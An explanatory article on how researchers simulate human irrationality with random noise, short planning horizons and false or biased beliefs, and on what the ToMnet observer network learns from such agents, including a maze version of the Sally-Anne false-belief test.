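# Random noise in simulated agents as a stand-in for human irrationality

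## Three ways to make a simulated agent err, and what random error leaves out

A simulated agent is a computer program that pursues a goal in an artificial environment, such as a maze, a cooking game or a stock market. Researchers often use such agents in place of people when they train neural networks to predict what people will do, work out what they want, or help them. People make mistakes, so an agent that always finds the best move is a poor substitute. Many designers therefore make some of the agent's choices random, and some limit how far ahead it can plan.

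Human mistakes are often less haphazard than random noise. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, report that builders of interactive systems commonly assume people are rational, with some allowance for randomness, and that this assumption is false. From the 1970s on, psychologists led by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented many situations in which people systematically break the rules of rational choice.

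### Why researchers simulate people

Human data are expensive to collect. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) aims to train a model to guess a person's goal while the person is still pursuing it, so that a household assistant can fetch the right plates in time. Training such a model on real households in the usual way would require someone to label what each person wanted and believed at every moment. Zhang, Lu and colleagues consider reliable labels of that kind extremely difficult and costly to collect on a large scale. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) raises the same problem for machines that share a task with a human partner.

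In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied reward inference, which means working out what an agent wants from what it does. Even if data on people were free, an experimenter could not score an inference without knowing what the person really wanted. Behaviour cannot settle that, because the inference itself starts from behaviour, and the same irrationality may distort what people report about their own wishes. An experimenter also cannot make a volunteer short-sighted but otherwise rational, because people have a mixture of irrationalities, some of them still undiscovered. With a simulated agent, the designer sets the goal and chooses the kind and degree of error.

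In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues give the same reason and add that simulation produces larger datasets than researchers could easily collect from people. They also call the absence of real people a core limitation of their analysis.

Many of these networks are observer networks, which are neural networks that learn to predict another agent's actions, goals or beliefs from its behaviour. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced one called the ToMnet. (Theory of mind is the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others.) Earlier systems relied on a hand-written model of the agent as a rational planner with some noise, but the ToMnet has no such model built in. It trains on recordings of a set of simulated agents, called the training population,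 until it needs only a few recordings of an unfamiliar agent to predict that agent's behaviour well.

The network's predictions for an agent it has never observed reflect what the agents in the training population had in common, so the choice of weakness matters a good deal. If every agent errs at random, the recordings contain no recurring mistake for the network to learn.

### Boltzmann choice, random actions and short planning

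An agent's goal takes the form of a reward, a number that the designer attaches to an outcome: 1 for reaching the exit of a maze, say, and −1 for falling into a pit. From the rewards the agent computes action values. The value of action a in situation s, written Q(s, a), is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and plays as well as possible from then on. Shah and colleagues give the standard recipe, the Bellman equation:

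Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for the action, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′. The sum runs over all the situations that might follow, and the maximum picks out the best next action a′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An optimal policy always picks an action with the highest value. To make an agent err, a designer can let the policy sometimes pick lower-valued actions or distort the values it relies on.

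Boltzmann choice, also called softmax choice, loosens the rule. The agent takes action a with probability

P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, b))

where the sum runs over every available action b. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0, as Chan and colleagues explain, the agent chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows its choices approach perfect rationality. Only differences in value count: an action worth d less than another is exp(β × d) times rarer. It follows that β has no meaning apart from the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so β = 5 in one study and β = 5 in another may describe agents of quite different skill. The formula remains a standard assumption in work on theory of mind; *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) applies it with β left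 at 1.

Epsilon-random action is cruder. With a fixed probability ε the agent ignores its plan and picks uniformly among all k available actions, the best one included. The best action therefore has probability 1 − ε + ε/k, and each of the others has ε/k. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (2024) turns ε into a measure of skill. Its simulated users cross a frozen lake by the path that a standard search algorithm finds, except for random moves at rate ε, and their "expertise" is 1 − ε. (They also share one gap in their knowledge, about which regions are slippery, and that gap is not random at all.)

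Suppose an agent has three actions, worth 1.0, 0.8 and 0. The table gives the probability of each.

| Action | Value | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 33% | 46% | 73% | 93% |
| Second-best | 0.8 | 33% | 37% | 27% | 3.3% |
| Worst | 0 | 33% | 17% | 0.5% | 3.3% |

The three actions are like three ways to drive home: a quick road, a slightly slower road, and a road that ends in a canal. The Boltzmann driver at β = 5 takes the slower road more than a quarter of the time and the canal road about once in 200 trips. Half of the epsilon-random driver's mistakes end in the canal, because it takes each wrong road equally often, however bad the result. The Boltzmann driver errs four times as often as the epsilon-random driver, but its average loss per trip is only about 50% higher (0.058 compared with 0.04).

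A planning-depth limit acts earlier, while the agent is still computing the value of its actions. In the version that Chan and colleagues use, the agent applies the Bellman equation for only h rounds. Each round lets the agent look one step further ahead, so after h rounds it accounts only for rewards within h steps. At h = 1, it considers only the immediate reward.

An agent stands in a corridor with a reward of 1 two steps to its left and a reward of 10 six steps to its right. The game ends when it collects either. An agent that looks three steps ahead computes a value of 1 for going left and 0 for going right, so it goes left every time it starts there. The same happens at any depth from two to five. At a depth of six, the agent goes right and collects the 10. If the three-step agent starts four squares further right, the 10 is only two steps away, and it collects the 10 every time.

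Some depth-limited agents estimate the value of the region beyond the horizon instead of treating it as worthless. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) gave their maze-walking agents a rough estimate of the value of the position where the search stopped, based on each exit's distance and reward. Such an agent might go right in the corridor after all if its estimate were good. It would still make recurring mistakes, but they would depend on where the estimate was misleading.

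Designers can also limit abilities other than planning. Simmons and colleagues slow their simulated partners' reactions and blur their perception of speed and tilt, within ranges taken from studies of human physiology. They report preliminary evidence that these partners play more like people than unconstrained agents do. Their study with human participants is still to come.

### Errors that recur

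A random error is a deviation from the best action that the agent draws independently each time, so past errors don't help predict the next one. A systematic error recurs in the same direction in similar situations, which makes it easier to predict from past errors. Boltzmann choice and epsilon-random action both produce random error. At β = 5, the chance that the agent in the table takes the second-best action ten times in a row is 0.268¹⁰, or about 2 in a million. A driver who mistakes the slower road for the faster one makes a systematic error and takes the slower road all ten times.

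Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a person who can walk to work by route A, B or C, of which B is the best. The person takes A for four days. A Boltzmann model that holds the rewards fixed still predicts B for the fifth day, as confidently as on the first, because the policy's probability for the next action, π(a | s), depends only on the present situation and not on earlier actions. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that real people are consistent, whether from habit, bias or limited computation. Their remedy, the Boltzmann policy distribution, applies the randomness to whole policies instead of single actions.

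If the random agents in a training population differ in β or ε, a run of mistakes is evidence that an agent errs often, which helps an observer predict how many more mistakes it will make. The run doesn't help the observer identify a personal habit, such as always turning right at the fountain.

Random choice also cannot represent the mistakes that people make most of the time, and more data does not fix this. Neither Boltzmann choice (with β at or above zero) nor epsilon-random action ever makes a worse action likelier than a better one. Suppose someone uses Boltzmann choice, with the true values of 1 and 10, to describe the three-step agent in the corridor, which always goes left. At β = 1, the formula gives going left a chance of about 1 in 8,000. Lowering β raises that chance, but only to one half, at β = 0, so the best available description of the agent is a coin toss. An observer who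 does not know the rewards could more easily explain the behavior by concluding that the agent prefers the 1, but this is worse because the conclusion is false.

Jacob and colleagues trace this failure to the formula, in which the probability of an action depends on its true value and not on how hard that value is to find. In one experiment, they built five maze agents with search depths of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, and fitted a Boltzmann model to the behaviour of each. The fitted values of β did not differ significantly. The experiment was a teaching example using agents built with depth limits, so it shows what a Boltzmann model can miss, but not how closely people resemble such agents.

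There is still a good case for random error, since people do waver. *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (2026) points to a long line of theories, from the random utility models of Luce and McFadden onward, that treat a person's choice as a draw from a probability distribution. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a derivation of Boltzmann choice from a model in which an agent must spend energy to find the best option, though it also calls for richer models of bounded rationality.

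Some noise is also necessary for a practical reason, however well or badly it describes human psychology. Zhang and colleagues score a guess about someone's goal by how probable the observed actions would be if the person had that goal. If the model of the person allowed no mistakes, a single stray step would reduce the probability of the true goal to zero.

Other designers do not claim that their simulated users are realistic. *CIRCLE* (2023), on search systems that ask the user clarifying questions, uses an epsilon-random simulated user with the stated aim of testing the system's robustness and limits. An unrealistic stand-in may be enough for some purposes. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) found that simulated users could teach an assistant useful ways of interacting even though they reproduced human behaviour imperfectly. In the trial with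 real people, however, participants answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, a pattern that the simulated users' simple rule for impatience was not designed to capture.

A depth limit makes an agent err in a consistent direction. The agent in the corridor makes no random choices, so anyone who has seen it turn away from the 10 once can predict that it will do so again. Researchers disagree about how to model limited mental capacity. In *Limited or Biased*, Liu, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2022) simulate human investors and distinguish departures from rationality caused by limited information and processing power from those caused by psychological bias. They model the investor of limited capacity with Boltzmann choice and describe the result as random error. Shah and colleagues also start from the idea that people cannot compute everything, but they model this limit with a short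 planning horizon. Without added noise, their agent's errors are systematic because it heads for nearby rewards every time.

### Myopia, false belief and biased belief

A depth limit makes an agent myopic, meaning that it gives too little weight to distant consequences or ignores them altogether. A shopper who buys the cheapest printer and spends the savings on ink within the year is myopic in the same way. A designer can also produce myopia without a depth limit, by lowering the discount factor γ. In the corridor, an agent that plans all the way to both rewards still takes the 1 if γ is below about 0.56, because discounting over the four extra steps to the 10 then reduces its value by more than a factor of ten. Hyperbolic discounting is a more elaborate form of discounting, in which the value of a reward rises steeply as it gets close.

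An agent with a false belief is wrong because it lacks information, though it may reason well from what it has. For example, a man might sensibly go to the fridge for milk, not knowing that his flatmate finished it during the night. Rabinowitz and colleagues tried their observer network on a version of the Sally-Anne test, the classic psychological test of whether someone recognises that others can hold false beliefs.

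A biased belief, by contrast, is wrong because the agent misjudges the evidence or probabilities it has. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. If the student has written papers before, they already had the information needed for a better estimate. An observer who assumes the student is rational apart from random noise cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

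Chan and colleagues build biased beliefs into the probabilities that the agent plans with. To model the illusion of control, people's tendency to overestimate their control over chance events, they raise each probability to a power n and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. If each step on an icy path has a 20% chance of a slip, an agent with n = 2 plans as if the chance were 0.04 / (0.64 + 0.04), about 6%. The agent reasons correctly from this wrong number, which can lead it along the edge of a pit again and again. A similar adjustment makes the agent an optimist by inflating the probability of good outcomes, or a pessimist by inflating the probability of bad ones.

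These errors are easy to confuse. In the corridor, a myopic agent goes left because the 10 lies beyond its horizon. An agent with a false belief may go left because it doesn't know the 10 exists. An agent with a biased belief may know about the 10, have walked there safely many times, and still put its chance of arriving at under one in ten. An observer can't distinguish these errors from a single recording, yet each calls for different help. Telling the agent about the 10 would turn the uninformed one around but not the biased one. With more recordings, the observer can distinguish the errors, provided they treat the repeated left turn as a clue to how the agent thinks.

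An observer network whose training errors all came from random choice may learn something about myopia, false belief and biased belief, or it may learn only to tolerate departures from optimal play. It is not yet known which. If training on agents with limited planning depth does teach a network about myopia, it is also unknown whether any of this carries over to mistaken beliefs.

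## An observer network trained on random and goal-seeking agents

Rabinowitz and colleagues built the ToMnet so that nobody would have to specify in advance how an agent plans or how much noise to allow. They mention that an observed agent may have systematic biases, and that an observer may need to allow for the agent's cognitive limitations. In principle, the network could learn about a recurring mistake, provided some agents in its training population make it.

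### How the ToMnet works

In each round of training, the ToMnet receives recordings of one agent's past games and predicts what the same agent will do in a new game. It gets no label identifying the agent and no information about the agent's rewards.

The observer consists of three smaller networks. The character net processes each past game separately, turns it into a short list of numbers, and adds the lists together to form the character embedding. The mental state net processes the current game up to the present move and produces a second set of numbers. The prediction net combines both sets with the current position. It outputs the probability of each possible next action, the probability that the agent will take each object on the board, and a map of the squares the agent is likely to visit.

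After each prediction, the training algorithm computes a loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the action the agent took. The loss is 0.1 if that probability was 90% and 4.6 if it was 1%, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. The algorithm adjusts the network to lower the average loss over the whole population. The network's fixed weights therefore come to hold the patterns that agents share, while the embeddings hold what is specific to each agent. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare the weights to a prior, meaning the probabilities before any evidence about an individual, and the embedding to a posterior, meaning the probabilities after it.

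### Agents with habits but no goals

The agents in the first experiment have no goals. They move on an 11 by 11 grid and have five actions: up, down, left, right and stay. Each agent has a fixed probability of taking each action, regardless of its position.

Rabinowitz and colleagues drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which randomly divides 100% among several options. The concentration parameter, α, sets how even the division tends to be. At α = 0.01, nearly all the probability goes to one action, so one agent almost always moves left and another almost always moves up. At α = 3, most agents use all five actions fairly often. Agents drawn with the same α form a species. For each species, the researchers sampled 1,000 agents and trained a separate ToMnet, which was given between zero and ten single moves by an agent and then predicted that agent's first move in a new maze.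 They left out the mental state net, which this task didn't require.

This problem has an exact solution. If an agent has made n moves, and n(a) of them were action a, the best possible prediction is

P(next action is a) = (α + n(a)) / (5α + n)

Before the first move, every action has a probability of 20%. If the agent then moves left once, the probability that it moves left again is 1.01 / 1.05, or about 96%, for α = 0.01, and 4 / 16, or 25%, for α = 3. The difference comes entirely from the population, since the evidence is the same in both cases. The trained ToMnets came close to these ideal predictions. Rabinowitz and colleagues do not find this surprising, given more general results about what networks can learn to infer.

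They then tested each network on species it had not trained on, and its predictions got worse. By the formula, an ideal observer adapted to α = 3 would have to see 105 lefts in a row before it gave another left a probability of 90%. The opposite mismatch leads to a higher loss. An observer adapted to α = 0.01 that has seen one move by an agent from the α = 3 species would have an average loss of about 3.5 on the next move, compared with 1.6 for guessing uniformly among the five actions.

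A ToMnet trained on both species learned to allow for both. If the two are equally common, an ideal observer puts the probability that an agent's next move is left at 61% after one left move and 84% after two, because the repetition suggests that the agent belongs to the more predictable species.

Rabinowitz and colleagues call these agents random, but if an agent almost always moves left, its past moves predict its next one very well. The ToMnet could infer such habits from very little evidence because many agents in its training population had them.

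### Agents with goals and no mistakes

In the second experiment, each maze contains up to four walls and four coloured objects. Taking an object gives the agent a reward between 0 and 1 and ends the game. The rewards again come from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.01, so a typical agent gets a high reward for one object and almost none for the rest. Each move carries a penalty of 0.01, and walking into a wall carries a penalty of 0.05. The agents plan by value iteration, repeatedly applying the Bellman equation until the action values stop changing, so their policies are optimal for their own rewards.

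From a recording of one game, the ToMnet predicted an agent's next move, route and final object in a new maze, and its predictions resembled what the agent did. Even with no recordings of an agent, it predicted sensible behaviour, such as moving out of corners or taking the only object within reach. In a version with a character embedding of two numbers, agents that preferred the same object had embeddings that were close together, although nobody had given the network the idea that agents have preferences.

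The experimenters then gave 20% of the agents a penalty of 0.5 for each step, instead of the usual 0.01. Suppose an agent's favourite object, worth 1, is six steps away, and a worthless object is two steps away. With the higher penalty, the favourite yields 1 − 3 = −2 and the worthless object yields −1, so the agent takes the worthless one, which ends the game and stops the penalties. With the usual penalty, the favourite yields 0.94 and the worthless object −0.02, so an ordinary agent walks the six steps.

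The ToMnet could often identify the kind of agent from one recording. If the agent had gone out of its way for a distant object, the network predicted that it would seek the same object from anywhere in a new maze. If the agent had taken the closest object, the recording was ambiguous, since that object might also have been its favourite. The network then tended to predict that the agent would take whatever was nearby.

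Neither experiment used Boltzmann choice or epsilon-random action to imitate human error. The agents in the first experiment have no goals. Those in the second choose at random only when several moves are equally good, so they make no mistakes. The paper's remaining experiments use agents with limited sight that learned by trial and error and play well but not perfectly. Rabinowitz and colleagues did not test the ToMnet on people and left the comparison with human judgements to future work.

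### Where later observer networks get their errors

Later work uses noise as one of several sources of variety. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that most datasets in this field are synthetic. It describes one network, ToMnet+ (2020), that learned social preferences from simulated agents that aimed to collect the most reward in the fewest steps. The second ToMnet experiment used much the same setup.

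Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, do use Boltzmann choice to select routes for simulated pedestrians, who walk among 24 places such as classrooms, gyms and places to eat. Each pedestrian picks an activity and then a place for it, leaving out any place it believes to be closed. It then draws its route from the k shortest paths to that place. All 24 places are open, so a pedestrian that thinks the canteen is closed has a false belief.

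The noise in this simulation affects only the route. A pedestrian may take a slightly longer way to the canteen, but the noise does not send it to the gym instead. If it avoids its favourite canteen day after day, the cause is a false belief that the designers added separately. Doering and colleagues assume that their agents are approximately rational, because strongly irrational routes would no longer indicate where someone is going. They tested the network only on simulated pedestrians.

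Other designers use agents that plan. In *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, Jha, Le and colleagues (2023) trained a ToMnet for comparison with their own method, using simulated drivers at a road junction. The drivers plan their routes and try to work out what the other drivers want and have noticed. They can be wrong about the road because buildings and other cars block their view. Here too, every test used simulated agents.

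In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated cook a random extra reward during training to create a varied set of partners for Overcooked, a two-player cooking game. The rewards were meant to represent implicit biases. A cook with a bonus for handling plates might keep reaching for plates when onions are needed. Each cook keeps the same bonus, so the resulting mistakes recur and an observer can learn to predict them.

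### The missing type

Mao and colleagues report that some researchers believe deep networks already capture human irrationality implicitly, because they map behaviour to mental states without assuming that anyone is rational. This view has some merit, since a network with no built-in theory of rationality has no such theory to conflict with evidence of a bias. But the network still learns which explanations are plausible from the agents it was trained on.

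A network that minimises the loss described above is rewarded for one thing, which is predicting the population it trains on. If that population consists of several types of agent, the best possible prediction is

P(next action | past) = Σ P(type | past) × P(next action | type)

where the sum runs over the types. The probability of each type is proportional to its share of the population, multiplied by the probability of each past action for that type. A type whose share is zero keeps a probability of zero, whatever the agent does.

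Suppose someone wants to eat salad for lunch but buys the doughnut on five visits to a café. The observer has learned from a population with three types of customer. Doughnut-lovers and salad-lovers each make up 47.5%, and the other 5% are tempted salad-lovers, who want the salad but give in when the doughnut is in front of them. Each type makes its typical choice 90% of the time and the other choice 10%.

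The five visits almost rule out an ordinary salad-lover, who would buy five doughnuts in a row only once in 100,000 times. The probability of a tempted salad-lover rises only from 5% to 9.5%. More doughnut purchases would not distinguish tempted salad-lovers from doughnut-lovers, because both types buy doughnuts equally often at the counter. Even after a thousand visits, the odds would still be 47.5 to 5 in favor of a doughnut-lover over a tempted salad-lover.

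Now the café lets customers order a day ahead. With the doughnut out of sight, the tempted type orders salad 90% of the time, while a doughnut-lover still orders a doughnut. One advance order of salad raises the observer's probability that the customer is the tempted type to 49%, and two raise it to 89%. The table compares this observer with one whose population was half doughnut-lovers and half salad-lovers. The last two columns give the predicted probability that the next advance order is a salad. If the customer is the tempted type, the correct probability is 90% throughout.

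| Evidence so far | Probability of the tempted type | Salad predicted, tempted type in population | Salad predicted, no tempted type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five doughnuts at the counter | 9.5% | 18% | 10% |
| … and one salad ordered ahead | 49% | 49% | 10% |
| … and two salads ordered ahead | 89% | 82% | 10% |
| … and five salads ordered ahead | Over 99.9% | 90% | 50% |

After the customer orders two salads in advance, the second observer is still almost certain that the customer loves doughnuts, and treats the salads as slips. After five, the evidence for its two types is exactly balanced, so it gives salad and doughnut equal odds. After a sixth, it puts the odds at 9 to 1 that the customer loves salad and slipped five times at the counter. Both accounts are wrong, even though the customer follows a simple rule.

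Adding random error to the population makes matters worse. Suppose 1% of the customers toss a coin every time, and the rest are doughnut-lovers and salad-lovers in equal numbers. After five doughnuts and five salads ordered in advance, the observer puts the probability that the customer is a coin-tosser at 63%. It has learned to allow for erratic people, so it treats the difference between advance orders and other orders as chance. An assistant that relied on the observer would have no reason to suggest ordering ahead, which is the one thing that would help.

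Besides including the right type of agent in the population, the designer has to include situations in which the types behave differently. If the training recordings contain only purchases at the counter, tempted salad-lovers and doughnut-lovers leave identical records, so training does not teach the network to distinguish them. Someone also has to decide which types to include, and according to a known impossibility result, behaviour alone cannot determine which goal and which bias produced it.

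The ToMnet's second experiment has a gap of this kind. Its population included agents that avoid distant objects because each step carries a penalty, but none that avoid them because they cannot plan that far. To an ideal observer, the three-step agent in the corridor, which ignores the 10 and takes the 1, would look like an agent with a high movement penalty. This reading gives the right prediction for many mazes, but it fails when the favourite object is five steps away and a worthless one is four steps away. An agent that loses 0.5 per step still prefers the favourite (a net reward of −1.5 compared with −2), whereas the three-step agent finds neither object within its planning range and has no reason to go towards either.

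Human observers seem to consider more types of agent than a pure noise model includes. In one experiment, *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) showed people 16 recorded runs of a game with doors, keys and gems, in which the agent sometimes blundered, and compared their guesses about the agent's goal with those of several Bayesian models. The model that allowed for mistaken plans as well as slips matched people's guesses better overall than a Boltzmann model, though models with only action noise did slightly better on runs where the agent merely slipped. The study suggests that people look for a reason behind a mistake before they attribute it to chance. Its models were hand-written, so it does not show that a trained network would learn to distinguish mistaken plans from slips.

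### How far the argument holds for real networks

The argument is exact only for an ideal observer, which a network can only approximate. The network in the first ToMnet experiment approximated it well, but on a very small problem. Training in the goal-seeking experiments used 2 million batches of 16 examples, or 32 million examples in all. Mao and colleagues cite a calculation by the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger that an infant learning to infer goals at this rate would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day for six months.

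In the pedestrian simulation, the network of Doering and colleagues fell well short of what was possible. They compared it with a hand-written Bayesian planner, the kind of model the ToMnet was supposed to replace. Halfway through a walk, the network named the right destination 36.3% of the time and the planner 34.8%. By the end, the planner was right 93.1% of the time and the network only 55.6%. The planner benefited from assumptions about walking that closely matched the simulator, and those assumptions would fit real pedestrians less well. Part of the gap also comes from the network's design, which averages the last step of a walk with all the earlier ones.

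Approximation can make the problem worse, because a network may miss an error that its training population contains. About 13.5% of the pedestrians' beliefs about places were false. The network's F1 score for detecting these was 0.39. (F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect score is 1, and a network that always answers "open" gets 0.) When Doering and colleagues raised the share of false beliefs to about 30%, the score rose to 0.52. A version trained without the belief component predicted destinations about as accurately as the full network, because false beliefs changed the destination too rarely to affect the average loss much. A network may miss a rare bias for the same reason, even if the designer carefully included it.

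Networks can also do better than the argument implies. An ideal observer follows the rules of probability for every possible record, but training constrains a network's predictions only for records that appear in the training data. In the café without tempted customers, a given sequence of five counter doughnuts and five advance salads would occur about six times in a million. The network's prediction after such a record has little effect on the training loss, so it depends on how the network generalises from more common records. That could bring the prediction closer to the truth or take it further away.

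Doering and colleagues tested generalisation with two patterns of false belief that were absent from training. In one, the pedestrians wrongly believed that two places were closed, neither of which had been closed in any training pattern. Accuracy at the end of a walk fell only slightly, from 55.6% to 51.9% for familiar pedestrians and from 56.9% to 55.9% for new ones. This small drop does not prove that the full network recognised the new patterns, because the network without beliefs had done as well in the standard tests. The new patterns also involved a kind of error already present in training, the belief that an open place is closed.

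Jha and colleagues ran a harder test at the road junction. They trained their networks on normal drivers, then replaced one of three drivers with an inattentive one, who paid no attention to other cars. The ToMnet predicted the drivers' actions much less accurately than the method that Jha and colleagues propose, in which networks suggest possible goals and an explicit planner checks them. That method considers what each driver may have failed to notice, so an inattentive driver is closer to what it already models. But the ToMnet was also less accurate than that method with normal drivers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of leaving inattentive drivers out of training. The ToMnet never correctly predicted that a driver would honk to warn another, although the drivers it trained on could do so.

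Ho and Griffiths regard the ToMnet as an important demonstration that standard methods can learn something like a theory of mind with enough data and computation. But they also cite Nematzadeh and colleagues, who found that standard networks have trouble representing false beliefs because they do not separate appearance from reality. Ho and Griffiths conclude that a network probably needs some built-in assumptions about rational action to capture human theory of mind.

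The best evidence against a strict reading of the training-prior argument comes from the ToMnet. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that it could predict how agents with limited sight act on false beliefs, even when its training data included none of the sudden changes that made those beliefs false.

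## False beliefs learned from agents with limited sight

The agents in the remaining ToMnet experiments cannot see the whole maze, and many of their mistakes follow from that. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained these agents by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network plays a game many times and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The mistakes were not programmed in, but arise when something an agent cannot see matters. The agent goes wrong in the same way each time, so an observer network can learn the pattern.

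### Blind agents, sighted agents and wall-followers

The mazes have the same 11 by 11 grid and four objects as before, plus a fifth item called the subgoal. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the subgoal and another 1 for taking its preferred object. The other three objects give no reward, and taking any of the four ends the game, so the agent does best if it visits the subgoal first. Each step reduces the agent's total reward by 0.005.

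Rabinowitz and colleagues trained three kinds of agent. Blind agents receive only their own last move and the reward it brought, but they can use memory to combine this information over time. Sighted agents without memory see a window of 5 by 5 squares centred on themselves. Sighted agents with memory have the same window and can remember what they saw earlier.

For each design, the researchers trained 33 networks and kept the 20 that earned the most. Ten of these supplied recordings for training the observer and ten for testing it. They turned each network into four agents with different favourites by relabelling the objects in its input. This gave 120 agents for training and another 120 for testing.

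The ToMnet's input included the whole maze, but not how much of it the agent could see. It also included four of the agent's past games and the current game up to a random moment. On unfamiliar agents, the ToMnet's average loss for the next move was 0.73, compared with 1.12 for a version without the character net and the mental state net. Those losses correspond to giving the agent's actual move a probability of about 48% and 33%. Each component lowered the loss on its own, and the loss was lowest with both.

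The network identified each agent's type from its past games. It predicted that a blind agent would walk until it hit a wall and then turn, that a sighted agent without memory would take whatever object it came across, and that a sighted agent with memory would explore the interior and look for the subgoal.

The researchers then restricted how much information the character embedding could carry, which pushes a network to keep only the distinctions that improve its predictions. The embeddings of the sighted agents without memory split into two groups that the researchers had not known about. Comparing the network's predictions for the two groups showed that some of these agents explore by keeping a wall on their left and others by keeping it on their right, two classic ways to get through a maze without memory. Random choice never produces this kind of personal habit, and the ToMnet learned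 to distinguish the two groups without labels.

### The swap test

An agent can acquire a false belief if the world changes while it isn't looking. Rabinowitz and colleagues set up a 10% chance that the four objects instantly trade places when an agent steps on the subgoal. The agent notices only if the change falls within its field of view. Otherwise its next move is the same as if nothing had happened. The agents had met such swaps during their own training and had learned to correct their course later.

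In the classic Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to her box. A child who understands false belief expects Sally to look in the basket when she returns. The researchers trained a ToMnet on 40 agents with memory and a 5 by 5 view, then used 40 others in a maze version of the test:

1. An agent that prefers the blue object sees it near the start.
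2. The researchers force the agent along a fixed path to the subgoal, which is either close to the blue object or further away.
3. When the agent arrives, the objects either swap or stay where they are.
4. The researchers measure how much the swap reduces the agent's probability of turning back towards the place where it saw the blue object.
5. They make the same measurement on the ToMnet's predictions.

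If the old location was within two squares, the swap sharply reduced the agent's probability of turning back. Beyond two squares, the swap had no effect, and the agent headed for where the object had been. The ToMnet predicted both patterns, even though it received the new positions of all the objects as input.

The network might have done well on a hand-built scenario by luck, so Rabinowitz and colleagues also sampled ordinary mazes in which the agent had seen its favourite on the way to the subgoal. They measured how much a swap changed the agent's behaviour using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The network again predicted that nearby swaps would change an agent's behaviour and that distant ones would mostly leave its next move unchanged. It also predicted that the agent would correct its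 course later.

The agents can see no farther than two squares, but the network learned a less abrupt limit and predicted some reaction to swaps that the agent could not have seen. When the researchers mixed agents with different ranges of sight, the network had to infer each agent's range from past games. It predicted that agents who could see farther would react to more distant swaps.

The most surprising result came from a network trained only on recordings of the same agents in mazes where the objects were never swapped. Its predictions in the sampled mazes still showed the same overall pattern. In those recordings, an object is always where the agent last saw it, so no agent ever walks to the wrong place because its memory is out of date.

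The training episodes probably contain many cases in which an agent passes three squares from its favourite object without seeing it and keeps searching. A network could learn from these cases that things outside an agent's window do not affect its next move, which may be enough to pass much of the test. A network that gives distant squares little weight will predict that a distant swap changes little, even if it keeps no record of what the agent believes. Rabinowitz and colleagues claim only an implicit understanding of false belief, and the result supports no more than that.

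The network did more than memorise a list of mistakes, because it learned enough about the agents' limited sight to predict a mistake that this limitation had not yet caused in training. The result does not show that the network can recognise a type of agent missing from its training population. Every agent in the test was of a familiar kind, with limited sight and a memory, and only the event was new.

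Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin are more sceptical in their short paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). They built a variant called ToMnet-N and repeated a false-belief test modelled on Sally-Anne. Their network predicted the agents' routes accurately, but they attribute its success mostly to pattern recognition, helped by the false-belief scenarios that made up about 10% of its training data. That explanation cannot account for the results of the original network trained without swaps, and they do not describe a comparable version of their own. Their network is also not a close copy of the original, because they removed the mental state net, which they suspected of encouraging shortcuts.

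### Why limited sight works better than noise

An observer can learn only how often an agent errs from random errors. When an agent has limited sight, the wrong move can be its most likely one, and an observer can predict when it will happen. The agent walks back to the old location if the swap was out of view, but not if it was in view. The agents also behave somewhat randomly because their training gave a small bonus for varied moves, but this randomness does not cause them to walk back.

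The designers restricted what the agents could see and trained them to earn as much reward as they could within that restriction. The agents' mistakes then depended on the maze, so the designers did not have to specify them. Rabinowitz and colleagues give the ToMnet's design little credit for the result because it is simple. They think an observer can learn that others act on their own beliefs about the world just by watching competent agents that see only part of it.

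### Predicting beliefs directly

The network in the swap test predicts only behaviour, so it cannot show a belief that has no immediate effect on behaviour. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore trained agents to report what they believed. After each step, an agent gave the probability that each object was on each of the 121 squares or absent. A new ToMnet then learned to predict these reports from the agent's moves alone.

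The model predicted that a swap in view would change the agent's report and that a swap out of view would not, again without a sharp boundary between the two. It also predicted more false beliefs for agents with smaller views. From past games, it easily distinguished blind agents from agents with a 3 by 3 view, but it barely distinguished a 7 by 7 view from a 9 by 9 view. Agents with those two larger views may behave too similarly for the distinction to help.

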